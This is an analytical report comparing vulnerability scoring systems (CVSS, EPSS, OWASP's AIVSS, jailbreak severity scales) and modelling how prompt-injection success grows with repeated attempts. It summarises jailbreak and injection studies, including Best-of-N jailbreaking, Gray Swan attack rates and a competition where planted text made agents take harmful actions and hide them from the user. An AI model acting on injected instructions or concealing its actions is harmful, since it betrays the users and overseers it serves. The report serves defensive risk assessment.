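A security team has limited time, so it needs the best available list of flaws to address first. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) tested how well CVSS and EPSS produce such a list. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as of 30 days after publication and selected the top 5% under each system. They then counted how many of these CISA added to the KEV catalog over the next 180 days, excluding any already listed.

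| | Published 17 March to 31 December 2025 | Published January to March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eligible flaws | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Flaws selected by each system | 1,919 | 758 |
| Eligible flaws later added to KEV | 40 | 11 |
| Caught by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Caught by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Possible CVSS range, depending on ties | 3 to 9 | 1 to 5 |
| Expected from a random selection | 2 | 0.6 |

EPSS did clearly better than CVSS in 2025. CVSS did better than chance, but it didn't separate flaws well at the top of its scale. In that period 3,743 flaws scored exactly 9.8, and there were only 1,678 places on the list for them. The researchers gave priority to the flaws published earliest. If they had broken the ties in the way most favorable to CVSS, it would have caught nine flaws, still far fewer than EPSS.

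The 2026 result doesn't show whether CVSS or EPSS is better at picking out exploited flaws. Selecting by CVSS found four of the 11 exploited flaws and selecting by EPSS found three, but a different rule for ties could have reversed the order. With so few flaws to find, one or two lucky selections make a large difference.

Most of the CVSS scores came from vendors and other organisations outside the NVD. Without those scores, CVSS would have caught only one exploited flaw in 2025, so a team's results can depend on which scores its software imports. This doesn't show that outside assessors are more accurate, because many flaws would have had no score at all without them.

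Neither system produced a good list in absolute terms. In 2025, the two lists together missed 21 of the 40 flaws, and fewer than 1% of the flaws that EPSS selected later entered the catalog. A forecast would often have come too late, and checking the catalog was more useful. CISA added 70 of the 2025 flaws to the catalog within seven days of publication and 60 more over the following 180 days.

### Is exploitation a fair test of CVSS?

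CVSS is meant to measure severity, so its scores can be right even if they don't predict exploitation. Koscinski and colleagues argue that all 13 exploited flaws should have scored above 9, but attackers may choose a flaw that does limited harm because it is easy to exploit and present on many machines. The evidence counts only against using CVSS alone to decide what to fix first.

These studies also didn't measure how much damage the attacks caused. They count a flaw once whether attackers used it on a single office computer or on a hospital network, so a list that catches fewer exploited flaws could prevent more damage than one that catches more.

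Another objection is that the KEV catalog is incomplete. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports evidence of exploitation for around 12,000 vulnerabilities every month, roughly ten times the number in the catalog at the end of 2024. Part of the gap comes from different standards of evidence, since the EPSS data include attack attempts. The catalog also focuses on US federal systems, and a flaw may stay off it if the vendor hasn't acknowledged the problem or released a patch.

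Exploited flaws missing from CISA's list make every ranking look worse than it is. Suppose CISA lists only one in ten exploited flaws and misses the rest at random. The share of selected flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 would then rise from 0.8% to about 8% for EPSS, and from 0.3% to about 3% for CVSS. EPSS would still do better than CVSS, and most of the flaws selected by either score would still be ones that nobody exploited. The comparison would change only if the missing flaws were mainly ones that CVSS ranked high and EPSS ranked low.

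Patching may also weaken the link between scores and attacks. If defenders quickly fix flaws with high scores, attackers have fewer targets and may turn to something else. A score that was accurate when assigned would then look too high.

*Ties at the Top* gives this argument some support. Among the 2025 flaws that CISA listed between 8 and 30 days after publication, a CVSS list drawn up on day 7 included 10 of 22, the same number as EPSS. For flaws listed after day 30, the CVSS list included only 5 of 40. CVSS did much better in the early weeks, when fewer organisations would have finished patching. But attackers may use the most severe flaws first, which would produce the same pattern. The pattern also did not recur in early 2026, when CVSS caught 2 of 6 early listings and 4 of 11 later ones.

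Patching is less likely to explain the older results, because Symantec recorded the attacks its products detected, which can include attacks on patched machines. Patching would lower those counts only if it discouraged attackers from trying.

### Could a model learn from attacks on AI agents?

For ordinary software, predictions of exploitation learned from past attacks are accurate enough to be useful, and they are improving. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the fifth version of EPSS, released in June 2026, scores 0.633 for ranking exploited flaws above others, up from 0.514 for the fourth. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect ranking would score 1. These are the developer's own figures, and outsiders cannot fully check them. CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has published criticism by a member of the EPSS working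 group, who calls the process opaque and warns that the donated data and labor behind it could disappear at any time.

A model like EPSS would be harder to apply to agents because it gives each entry in the public vulnerability list a single probability. The small practice and the finance department that use the same mail assistant would therefore get the same probability, although an attacker has far more to gain from the finance department.

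EPSS also depends on sensors that can recognise an attack, because it estimates the chance that someone will observe exploitation activity. Many attacks on ordinary software leave distinctive patterns in network traffic, but a malicious instruction to an agent can be a polite sentence in an email. A sensor built for network attacks would probably miss it. A model trained on records from such sensors could wrongly predict that attackers will rarely exploit agents.

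The model would also have far fewer examples to train on. If researchers had catalogued 500 agent flaws and attackers had exploited 2.6% of them, the share in Allodi and Massacci's data, the model would have just 13 exploited flaws. The true rate for agent flaws could be much higher or lower, and would be hard to estimate from a small catalog.

Attackers' methods may also change faster than the model. The fourth version of EPSS was in use from March 2025 to June 2026. Its probabilities changed daily with new information, but the patterns it had learned stayed the same. That is reasonable if attackers keep preferring widely used products with public attack code. But the wording of a successful prompt injection may stop working as soon as a vendor updates a filter or replaces the language model. A forecast for agents would probably stay accurate longer if it relied on what attackers stand to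 gain, such as access to private data or the ability to make payments.

Even for ordinary software, past attacks may become a poorer guide to future ones as AI makes new attacks cheaper. *FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) used AI agents to build small test applications around 603 known flaws and then attack them, at an average cost of $1.50 per flaw. The agents triggered about 68% of the flaws, and their success rate was nearly the same for flaws with high and low scores, under both CVSS and EPSS.

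That flat rate is weak evidence about the scores, because 179 of the 194 failures happened before any attack, when the system could not build or run a test application. Once an application was running, the agents triggered the flaw 96.5% of the time. The applications lacked the defences of real systems, so real attacks would be harder. But if attackers can try almost any flaw with little effort, they have less reason to concentrate on the few that were once worth writing attack code for. EPSS was trained on data from a period when writing that code took much more effort.

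A useful record of attacks on agents would therefore include failed attempts as well as successful ones. For each attempt, it would list the text of the attack, the version of the language model, the tools the agent could use and the outcome. Failures would provide many more examples for training a model, and they would show whether an attack that once worked still does.

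## How do the scores designed for AI systems work, and what do they leave out?

There is still too little data on attacks against agents to train a model on, so the people who design scores for AI systems rely mainly on their own judgement. The most detailed score for agents is AIVSS, which raises a flaw's CVSS score according to how much freedom the agent has. Other scales grade jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards.

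AIVSS is unfinished. OWASP published version 0.5 to collect comments and planned to release version 1.0 soon after. The current version, 0.8, came out on 19 March 2026 (announced by project leader Ken Huang in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, 2026).

### How AIVSS reaches a number

OWASP explains the idea with a database flaw that scores 8.0 under CVSS. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor without asking anyone. AIVSS therefore uses the CVSS score as a floor and adds part of the difference between that score and 10, based on the agent's abilities.

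The assessor starts with a CVSS v4.0 base score. OWASP rules out v3.1 scores because the two versions' metrics are not directly comparable. It also wants the ratings for subsequent systems to cover everything the agent can reach through its tools, its delegated permissions and its messages to other agents.

Next, the assessor rates ten factors:

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | A human approves every action | Acts alone only in sandboxes or non-critical work | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
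| Tools | None, or read-only | Some write access, tightly restricted | Broad and powerful, such as cloud administration |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural language for questions, not actions | Natural language directly drives actions |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as the user's location | Acts on broad signals from its environment |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same action | Limited variation, strict guardrails | High variation, weak guardrails |
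| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | No way to trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching | Takes on new roles as it runs |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex coordination |
| Self-modification | None | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools, or write and run code |

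Two multipliers complete the formula:

- Uplift = (10 − base) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS = (base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The default is 0.97. OWASP sets the first two values close together because an attack on an agent is often plain text that anyone can copy, and because attackers increasingly use AI to turn a published description into a working attack.

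The mitigation factor is 1 if defences are absent or ineffective, 0.83 if they are incomplete or untested against realistic attacks, and 0.67 if they are validated and consistently enforced. The default is 1 because OWASP considers defences for agents frequently incomplete or easy to bypass. The minimum is 0.67 because, according to OWASP, agents behave in ways that no tested defence can fully cover. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional. The designers agreed on it among themselves and plan to adjust it as organisations report how well their defences work.

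In OWASP's tool misuse example, an attacker feeds malicious instructions to an internet-facing agent, which uses its code-generation tools to infect internal systems. The base score is 9.4. Eight factors get a 1, and Persistence and Self-modification get 0.5 each, for a sum of 9. The uplift is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.52, which raises the score to 9.92, rounded to 9.9.

### Testing the formula

The factors have very different effects depending on the base score. With no mitigation and the default threat multiplier, the possible results are:

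| CVSS base | Lowest AIVSS | Highest AIVSS | Effect of half a point on one factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.4 | 9.4 | 10.0 | 0.03 |
| 5.8 | 5.8 | 9.9 | 0.20 |
| 2.1 | 2.1 | 9.8 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 9.7 | 0.49 |

The ten factor ratings barely change the score of a flaw that is already Critical, but they account for most of the score when the base is low. In OWASP's example with a base of 2.1, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The factor sum of 6.5 raises the score to 7.1, which is High.

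That result depends on a single rating. OWASP gives the assistant a full point for Self-modification because it "updates its own goal state", but under the rubric, only agents that can alter tools or control flow, or generate and run code, qualify for a full point. Half a point seems closer to the rubric and would lower the score to 6.7, which is Medium.

The most awkward case, in the last row of the table, is a flaw with no impact. Its CVSS score is 0, but the AIVSS formula still adds the uplift. In the tool misuse agent, which has a factor sum of 9, such a flaw would score 8.7. The web server that only reveals its version, which most CVSS users already overrated, would be rated High if it belonged to that agent. A rule that a base score of 0 always gives a final score of 0 would fix this.

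Without mitigation, the formula gives a weighted average of the base score and 10. When the factor sum is 9, the result is 8.73 + 0.127 × base, so any flaw with a base score of 1.8 or more is Critical. Assessors can rate the factors differently for different flaws in one agent, which restores some of the spread. Even so, OWASP's ten worked examples have base scores in all four severity bands, but seven of the final scores are Critical and three are High. Scores like these may help a company decide which agents to restrict, but they give little guidance to a team with forty flaws in one powerful agent.

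OWASP treats a large uplift as a sign that the deployment, rather than the flaw, is the main source of risk, and in such cases it recommends reducing the agent's autonomy, tools or memory. This is sensible, especially for prompt injection, where there may be nothing to patch. OWASP also warns that patching alone won't materially reduce the score, but this is partly because of how the score is calculated. If a patch removed all the harm in the goal-shifting example, the formula would still give 6.3.

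The factors also count equally, regardless of how much each contributes to the harm. For example, suppose two imaginary agents have the same flaw, with a base score of 8.0. One follows natural-language instructions, acts without approval and has powerful tools, but it behaves predictably, keeps good logs and has no memory. Its factor sum is 3, so it scores 8.6. The other can only read, and a human approves everything it does. It answers questions in natural language, behaves unpredictably, keeps poor logs and remembers past sessions. Its factor sum is 3.5, so it scores 8.7, although it can do far less damage.

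Mitigation has a blunter effect, because one choice among three values can move a flaw down two severity bands. Strong mitigation multiplies the score by 0.67, which lowers the tool misuse example from 9.9 to 6.6, and mitigation can't lower it any further. That seems too high if the defence really does close off the attack. But the same multiplier limits scores to 6.7, so no flaw with strong mitigation can be High. Partial mitigation limits them to 8.3, which rules out Critical. Mitigation can also push a score well below the CVSS base, which AIVSS was supposed to treat as a floor. A restriction on tools can count twice, once as a lower Tools rating and again as mitigation.

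### Adding up ordinal ratings

OWASP states that AIVSS scores are ordinal, which means they rank vulnerabilities but don't show how much one differs from another in severity. It tells users not to average the scores and advises treating 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical.

This advice is hard to reconcile with the formula, which averages a CVSS score with 10. The formula also assumes that the step from None to Partial is as large as the step from Partial to Full, and that a point for Identity is worth as much as a point for Autonomy. But "partial" doesn't have to mean exactly half. In another of OWASP's examples, false data leads an agent to shut down a city's water supply. If Partial were worth a quarter instead of half, the score for this example would fall from 9.2 to 8.9, from Critical to High, even though the agent and the attack were the same.

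The CVSS formula breaks these rules and still ranks flaws much as experts would, but FIRST fitted its constants to experts' judgements. OWASP describes no comparable fitting for AIVSS.

The nearest thing to a test of the formula is a December 2025 survey in which project contributors ranked the ten risk categories that the examples illustrate. They ranked access control violations first, followed closely by attacks on critical systems and goal manipulation. Cascading failures, where one agent's errors spread to others, came near the bottom. In the worked examples, however, goal manipulation has the lowest score (7.1), while cascading failures score 9.4. The two orders don't have to match, because each example is a single scenario and a mild case of a serious category can deserve a low score. Still, the survey provides little support for the formula.

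OWASP also argues that its data supports treating the ten risks as closely connected, because the contributors' average scores for them covered at most 31% of the possible range. But the averages would also be close together if contributors disagreed with each other. OWASP is drafting a version of SSVC for agents to complement the severity bands.

### Where are the attacker's budget and reversibility?

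AIVSS accounts for some of what an attacker needs. The CVSS base covers prior access, and the threat multiplier partly reflects skill, since copying a published attack takes less skill than inventing one. No term covers money, time or the number of attempts.

OWASP recognises that attacks on agents succeed only some of the time and calls for assessments to shift from "exploitability" to "probability", but its formula does not include a measured success rate. The closest factor is Non-determinism, which raises the score when the agent's behaviour varies more. An injection that works every time on a predictable agent can therefore score lower than one that works occasionally on an erratic agent.

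In the goal-shifting example, OWASP does consider attempts, rating Attack Complexity as High partly because the attack takes trial and error. But FIRST's guidance for v4.0 excludes the number of attempts from that metric. OWASP also counts the attacker's own conversation with the assistant as User Interaction, which under CVSS means an action by someone other than the attacker. Correcting either rating would raise the base score. If the designers of a scoring system misapply these metrics, its users probably will too.

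The threat multiplier barely changes when there is evidence of real attacks. If criminals began using the goal-shifting attack, its score would rise only from 7.1 to 7.2. For ordinary software, Allodi and Massacci's data showed a wide gap between published attack code and actual use. OWASP may be right that the gap is narrower for agents, because the attack is just text, but nobody has tested this prediction on a large set of agent flaws.

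No term measures whether damage can be undone. OWASP mentions irreversible data loss when it describes the risks, but its Persistence factor measures how long the agent remembers, not how long the damage lasts. An assessor could count good backups as mitigation, because OWASP accepts defences that reduce impact, but a single three-level rating would have to cover backups, message filters, payment approvals and every other defence.

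In the mail assistant example, the small practice might get half a point for Tools because of its €200 payment limit, while the finance department gets a full point. If the base were 9.0, that difference would change the score by 0.05 points. The factor sum wouldn't depend on the chance that a malicious email works, the number of mailboxes or the 30 days for recovering deleted files.

### Eight raters and 25 threats

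*Beyond the Mandate*, published in August 2026, provides the best evidence on whether people apply AIVSS consistently. It catalogues 48 threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's system for letting AI agents shop and pay on a user's behalf. One rater scored all 48 threats, and eight other people from universities and industry then scored 25 of them.

All eight raters scored the same five threats. The researchers split the other 20 into two batches of ten and gave each batch to four raters, so each rater scored 15 threats, for 120 ratings in total. After two practice examples, the raters independently rated each threat on the 11 CVSS v4.0 base metrics and the ten agent factors, without seeing a formula. The researchers then calculated the scores and severity bands, so any disagreement came from the ratings rather than the arithmetic.

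The target was an AC2 whose 95% confidence interval stayed at or above 0.61.

| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AC2 | 0.984 | 0.963 to 1.000 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.802 | 0.520 to 0.978 |
| Exact agreement between pairs of raters | 0.923 | 0.846 to 0.980 |

In addition, 111 of the 120 ratings (92.5%) gave the same band as the original rater's.

AC2 easily met the target, but the target was very lenient. Because the researchers squared the gaps between bands, a disagreement between neighbouring bands counted only a ninth as much as one between Low and Critical. If two raters each tossed a coin to choose between Medium and High for every threat, they would agree about half the time, and their AC2 would be about 0.89, while their alpha would be about 0. The researchers acknowledge that 0.61 is not a validated cutoff for AC2 and advise reading AC2 together with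 the other two statistics.

Alpha is a stricter measure, but it depends on the mix of bands. If every threat were rated Medium or High, with exact agreement of 92.3%, alpha would be about 0.85 if half the threats were High, 0.72 if one in six were, as in the full catalogue, and 0.57 if one in ten were. With only 25 threats, a few different ratings can change the estimate substantially, which helps explain why its interval reaches down to 0.520.

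The 92.5% match is more convincing. Four of the five threats that everyone rated were High in the original scoring, so at least 32 of the 120 ratings were of High threats. A rater who answered Medium every time would have matched at most 73% of the original bands, so the raters clearly did recognise differences between threats. But the original bands were one person's judgement, so the match supports the reliability of the ratings and doesn't show that the bands are right.

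The researchers also calculated this result with an older formula, version 0.5, which averages the base score and the factor sum before applying the two multipliers. One of their threats is an attacker who plants misleading text where a shopping agent will read it before a payment is signed. With a base score of 8.3 and a factor sum of 6.5, it scores 7.2 under version 0.5 and 9.4 under version 0.8. Another threat, the reuse of an old payment authorisation, has a base score of 8.9 and a factor sum of 4 in the simplest setup. Its score rises from 6.3 (Medium) to 9.3 (Critical). These conversions are approximate because version 0.8 replaced a planning factor with the natural-language factor.

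Raters might agree on bands even more often under the newer formula, because it puts so many agent flaws in the same band. A repeat of the study would need to include many flaws with low base scores, where half a point on a factor matters most.

### How Anthropic grades jailbreaks

Jailbreak scales address a different problem, in which the model's user is the attacker. Demand for them comes partly from disputes over how serious reported jailbreaks are. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave writes that AI companies are willing to listen to reports but tend to dispute their severity. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of those companies. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that because jailbreaks will never be fully solved, organisations need a shared measure of severity to set priorities.

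In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which covers jailbreaks that help with hacking. It hopes that companies and governments will use the scale to describe risks to each other in consistent terms. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores four axes:

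- **Capability gain:** How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools already available? The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth:** On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does the same technique work? A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization:** How much effort and skill with language models does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
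- **Discoverability:** How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? One that is already public gets full marks, while one that takes months of specialist work scores 0.

The sum of the four scores determines the level. If capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. AIVSS has no such rule for flaws that do no harm.

Adding the scores makes more sense here than in AIVSS. If each point on an axis stands for a several-fold increase, adding points is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities. A jailbreak that works on ten times as many targets and takes a tenth of the effort could plausibly be a hundred times as dangerous. This reasoning holds only if the points on each axis represent roughly equal multiples, and Anthropic says only that the scale is logarithmic in spirit.

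An assessor may raise the final level but may not lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include an output that is dangerous by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, and a jailbreak that will take a long time to fix. This rule makes it harder for a company to understate the severity of a report about its own model, but whoever scores the four axes can still choose low values.

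A jailbreak's level can fall when circumstances change, so it depends on the date of the assessment. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in popular logging software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output gives an attacker nothing new and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

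The scale covers more of the attacker's budget than AIVSS does. It includes skill, effort and the time needed to find the technique. It also lowers capability gain when only some of the outputs work and an expert has to sort through them. It does not measure money, the number of attempts, or whether victims could undo the damage. Its allowance for slow fixes concerns how soon the developer can fix the vulnerability, not whether victims can recover what an attacker has taken.

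### Other jailbreak scales

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed its own system in November 2026. It resembles CVSS and grades jailbreaks by the capabilities an attacker gains, their scope and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, 2026). These criteria are close to the first three of Anthropic's axes. Developers could compare reports more easily if they settled on one scale, but because they all build models, their agreement would not be independent evidence that the criteria are right.

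A bug-bounty programme for AI models measures something quite different. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses this formula:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects covered + 0.3 × average fidelity)

In its example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and has an average fidelity of 80%, for a score of 6.95. These inputs are easier to count than expertise or effort, which should help different assessors agree. But the formula doesn't compare the output with what an attacker could already find elsewhere. A jailbreak that reliably extracts public information from every model could score 10 with this formula but CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale. Rankings based on an attack's cost are meant to measure more directly what the attack requires of the attacker.

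### From jailbreaks to hijacked agents

None of these jailbreak scales covers the hijacking of an agent. A jailbreak helps a user who wants to harm others, whereas the victim of a prompt injection attack is usually the user. The model's actions in such an attack may also look routine, such as forwarding a contract.

Capability gain can still be adapted by comparing what an attacker can do through the agent with what the same attacker could do without it. EchoLeak would score high because an outsider who could only send email gained access to internal files. Tricking an agent that only reads public web pages and can't act on them would score close to 0.

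Breadth could describe how many deployments the same injected text compromises. An injection that works on one company's customised assistant is less serious than one that works unchanged on every copy of a popular product. Ease of weaponization and discoverability need little change, though both would have to account for attackers who use AI to write and test their messages. Assessments of agents would also need dates.

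The case for letting scorers use their discretion only to raise scores is weaker for agents. The rule addresses the worry that companies will play down flaws in their own products, but when vendors disagreed with the NVD about ordinary software, they tended to give the higher score. The rule could also add to the crowding of scores at the top of the scale.

Anthropic's highest level describes a jailbreak that would be very useful to attackers in general. It doesn't describe the damage that one hijacked agent could do to its owner, so that harm needs to be treated separately.

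## How does an attacker's success grow with repeated attempts?

An attacker whose injection fails can usually send another. Ten attempts can turn a small chance of success into a large one or barely change it, depending on why the earlier attempts failed, but CVSS and AIVSS have no term for the number of attempts. This section covers an attacker who keeps trying without learning from failures. One who revises the message after each failure will generally do better.

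### The formula for retries

Suppose every attempt on a target has the same probability p of success. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case the attacker succeeds at least once:

Success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In the small practice described earlier, one malicious email in 200 works. Ten emails give an attacker a 4.9% chance of at least one success, and 100 emails give 39%. In the finance department, where one in three works, ten emails give a 98% chance.

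Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the attempts are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success. Repeated attempts on an agent can be close to independent because its responses are partly random. But resending the same email achieves nothing if a filter recognises and blocks its text, or if the model always picks the most likely next word and so gives the same answer to the same input. Defenders may also notice a run of strange messages and block the sender.

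Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested whether repeated attempts are independent on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. They gave it a summarising task with a planted instruction to call a tool, and ran each of 174 prompts twice. The results varied 1.24 times as much as independent attempts would, as would be expected if two runs of the same prompt tend to agree.

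The best of the researchers' six prompt wordings worked about half the time. From that rate, they calculated that ten independent attempts would succeed 99.6% of the time, compared with 93.6% for ten copies of one prompt. An attacker who resends one prompt would therefore fail 16 times as often (6.4% against 0.4%). The researchers didn't run the ten attempts, and two runs per prompt are little evidence for predicting the results of ten.

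### Easy and hard targets

Retries also help less when some targets are much harder than others. Imagine two groups of 1,000 mail assistants. In group A, each attempt has a 1% chance of success against any assistant. In group B, each attempt has a 10% chance against 100 of the assistants, and the other 900 are immune, perhaps because their owners have switched off outgoing mail. A tester who sends one email to each assistant can expect ten successes in either group, a 1% success rate.

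After ten emails to each assistant, the attacker can expect to have hijacked 9.6% of group A and 6.5% of group B. After 100 emails, the figures are 63% and 10%. By then the attacker has hijacked nearly every vulnerable assistant in group B, so more emails add almost nothing there.

If attempts on each target are independent and the average single-attempt success rate is p, the average chance of success within k attempts is between p and 1 − (1 − p)^k. It is highest when every target has the same success rate, because in a mixed group the attacker wastes attempts on targets that can never be compromised. With p = 1% and k = 100, the range is 1% to 63%, which is too wide to be of much use to a security team.

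An attacker who doesn't care which assistant is compromised is better off. Sending one email to each of 100 randomly chosen assistants has about a 63% chance of at least one success in both groups, because each email reaches a new target. Anthropic makes this point in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the report of test results published with the model). An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. A vendor with thousands of customers should worry about this kind of attack, while a single customer has more reason to ask how well its own assistant would withstand repeated attempts.

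### Where the power law comes from

Real targets usually vary in how vulnerable they are, rather than dividing neatly into vulnerable and immune. A beta distribution with parameters a and b is a convenient way to describe how p varies between 0 and 1. The density of targets at each value of p is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1), and the average p is a/(a + b). The smaller a is, the more targets have p near zero.

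Averaging (1 − p)^k over this distribution gives the share of targets that survive k attempts:

Surviving share = b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

Each factor is the chance that a target that has withstood every attempt so far also withstands the next. The factors get closer to 1 as the easy targets drop out. For large k, the product is approximately a constant times k^(−a), which is a power law. When a = 1 and b = 99, most of the numerators and denominators cancel, and the surviving share is exactly 99/(99 + k).

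The hardest targets determine the exponent a. After k attempts, the attacker has succeeded against most targets with p well above 1/k and failed against most with p well below 1/k. For large k, the share of targets with p below 1/k is proportional to (1/k)^a, so the share not yet compromised falls at the same rate.

All four groups in this table have the same single-attempt success rate:

| Values of p | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
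| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% for every target | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Beta, a = 1, b = 99 | 1% | 9.2% | 50% | 91% |
| Beta, a = 0.1, b = 9.9 | 1% | 7.0% | 22% | 37% |
| 10% for a tenth, 0 for the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |

At ten attempts the rows are still fairly close. A test that stops there can't say much about what happens at 1,000.

Hughes, Price and colleagues found power laws of this sort in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024). Their program repeatedly sent a model the same forbidden request with random changes, such as scrambled letters and odd capitals, without using the refusals to guide later attempts. With 10,000 tries per request, it succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024. The negative logarithm of the success rate fell roughly as a power of the number of tries. When most requests have succeeded,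 this quantity nearly equals the share that have not.

This looked odd, because under the retry formula the chance of failing on any single request falls exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains that although failure on each request does fall exponentially, the average over many requests follows a power law if enough of them have a tiny chance of success. One Llama model had too few such requests, so its failures fell faster than a power law.

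### Repeated attacks on agents

The published figures for agents also rise more slowly than they would if every target were equally hard. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from Gray Swan, a security firm that tests AI models. Strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If each attempt had a 4.7% chance of success on every target, the rates would have been 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100.

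The contrast between types of task was even sharper for Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat, attacks on an agent that operated a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If every target had been equally vulnerable, with a 17.8% chance of success on each attempt, 20 attempts would have been enough to reach 98%. In coding tasks, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts.

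More recent models do much better on Gray Swan's benchmark. The September 2026 card covers 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, chosen because they tended to work on several models:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other companies' models, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against the most resistant one and between 24% and 53% of the time against most. Gray Swan may have tested these models with different safeguards, so the comparison may not be perfectly even.

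If all targets had been equally vulnerable, attacks on Fable 5 would have succeeded 8.6% of the time within 15 attempts, instead of 6.5%. Fable 5.1's results match the formula. The card records five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, and with that value the formula gives the published 0.7% and 1.0%. Rounding the rate to 0.1% would give 1.5% instead of 1.0%. Five successes are too few to show whether the targets differ in vulnerability.

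Anthropic has since released newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 in November.

The September card also has a harsher coding test, with 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios. The attacker is Shade, a Gray Swan tool that had trained on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. Some runs used probes, detectors that check incoming material for planted instructions before the model acts on it. The last column applies the retry formula to each success rate, assuming all 40 scenarios are equally hard.

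| Model (with extended thinking) | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Expected if equally hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 | 40 |
| Fable 5.1 with probes | 2.05% | 18 | 39 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 | 40 |
| Opus 5 with probes | 0.39% | 11 | 22 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 | 18 |

Successes clearly cluster in some scenarios. Differences in difficulty would produce this pattern, but so would an attacker that repeats a message once it has worked, which Shade could do because it can refine its attacks. The Fable 5.1 rows also mostly describe an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because a safety classifier sent that model 95% of the answered requests in the test without probes.

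For Fable 5.1, the probes cut successful attempts by 78% but cut the number of scenarios with at least one success by only 42%. The first figure is more relevant to a company that expects one stray injection, and the second to a company that expects a persistent attacker.

Retries help attackers least against defences that follow fixed rules. Aljumaily and colleagues also ran 13 tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model in the same family, and estimated success over several attempts from the measured rate on each task. With strict checks on the details of every tool call, the attacker's best wording succeeded in 23% of cases with either one attempt or ten, which is consistent with an attack that always works on three of the tasks and never on the rest. With a defence that marks untrusted text and warns the model about it, success rose from 44% with one attempt to 60% with ten, so the advantage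 of the fixed rules grew from 21 percentage points to 37.

### A public attack competition

Successes also cluster when people attack agents by hand. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. They planted text in an email, file or web page that the agent would read. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave any sign of it out of its final reply.

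Success per chat ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each chat was a single attempt, and participants submitted only about a quarter of their chats for judging. Across all models, 3.2% of chats and 12.8% of submissions succeeded, so the success rate is four times as high per submission as per chat.

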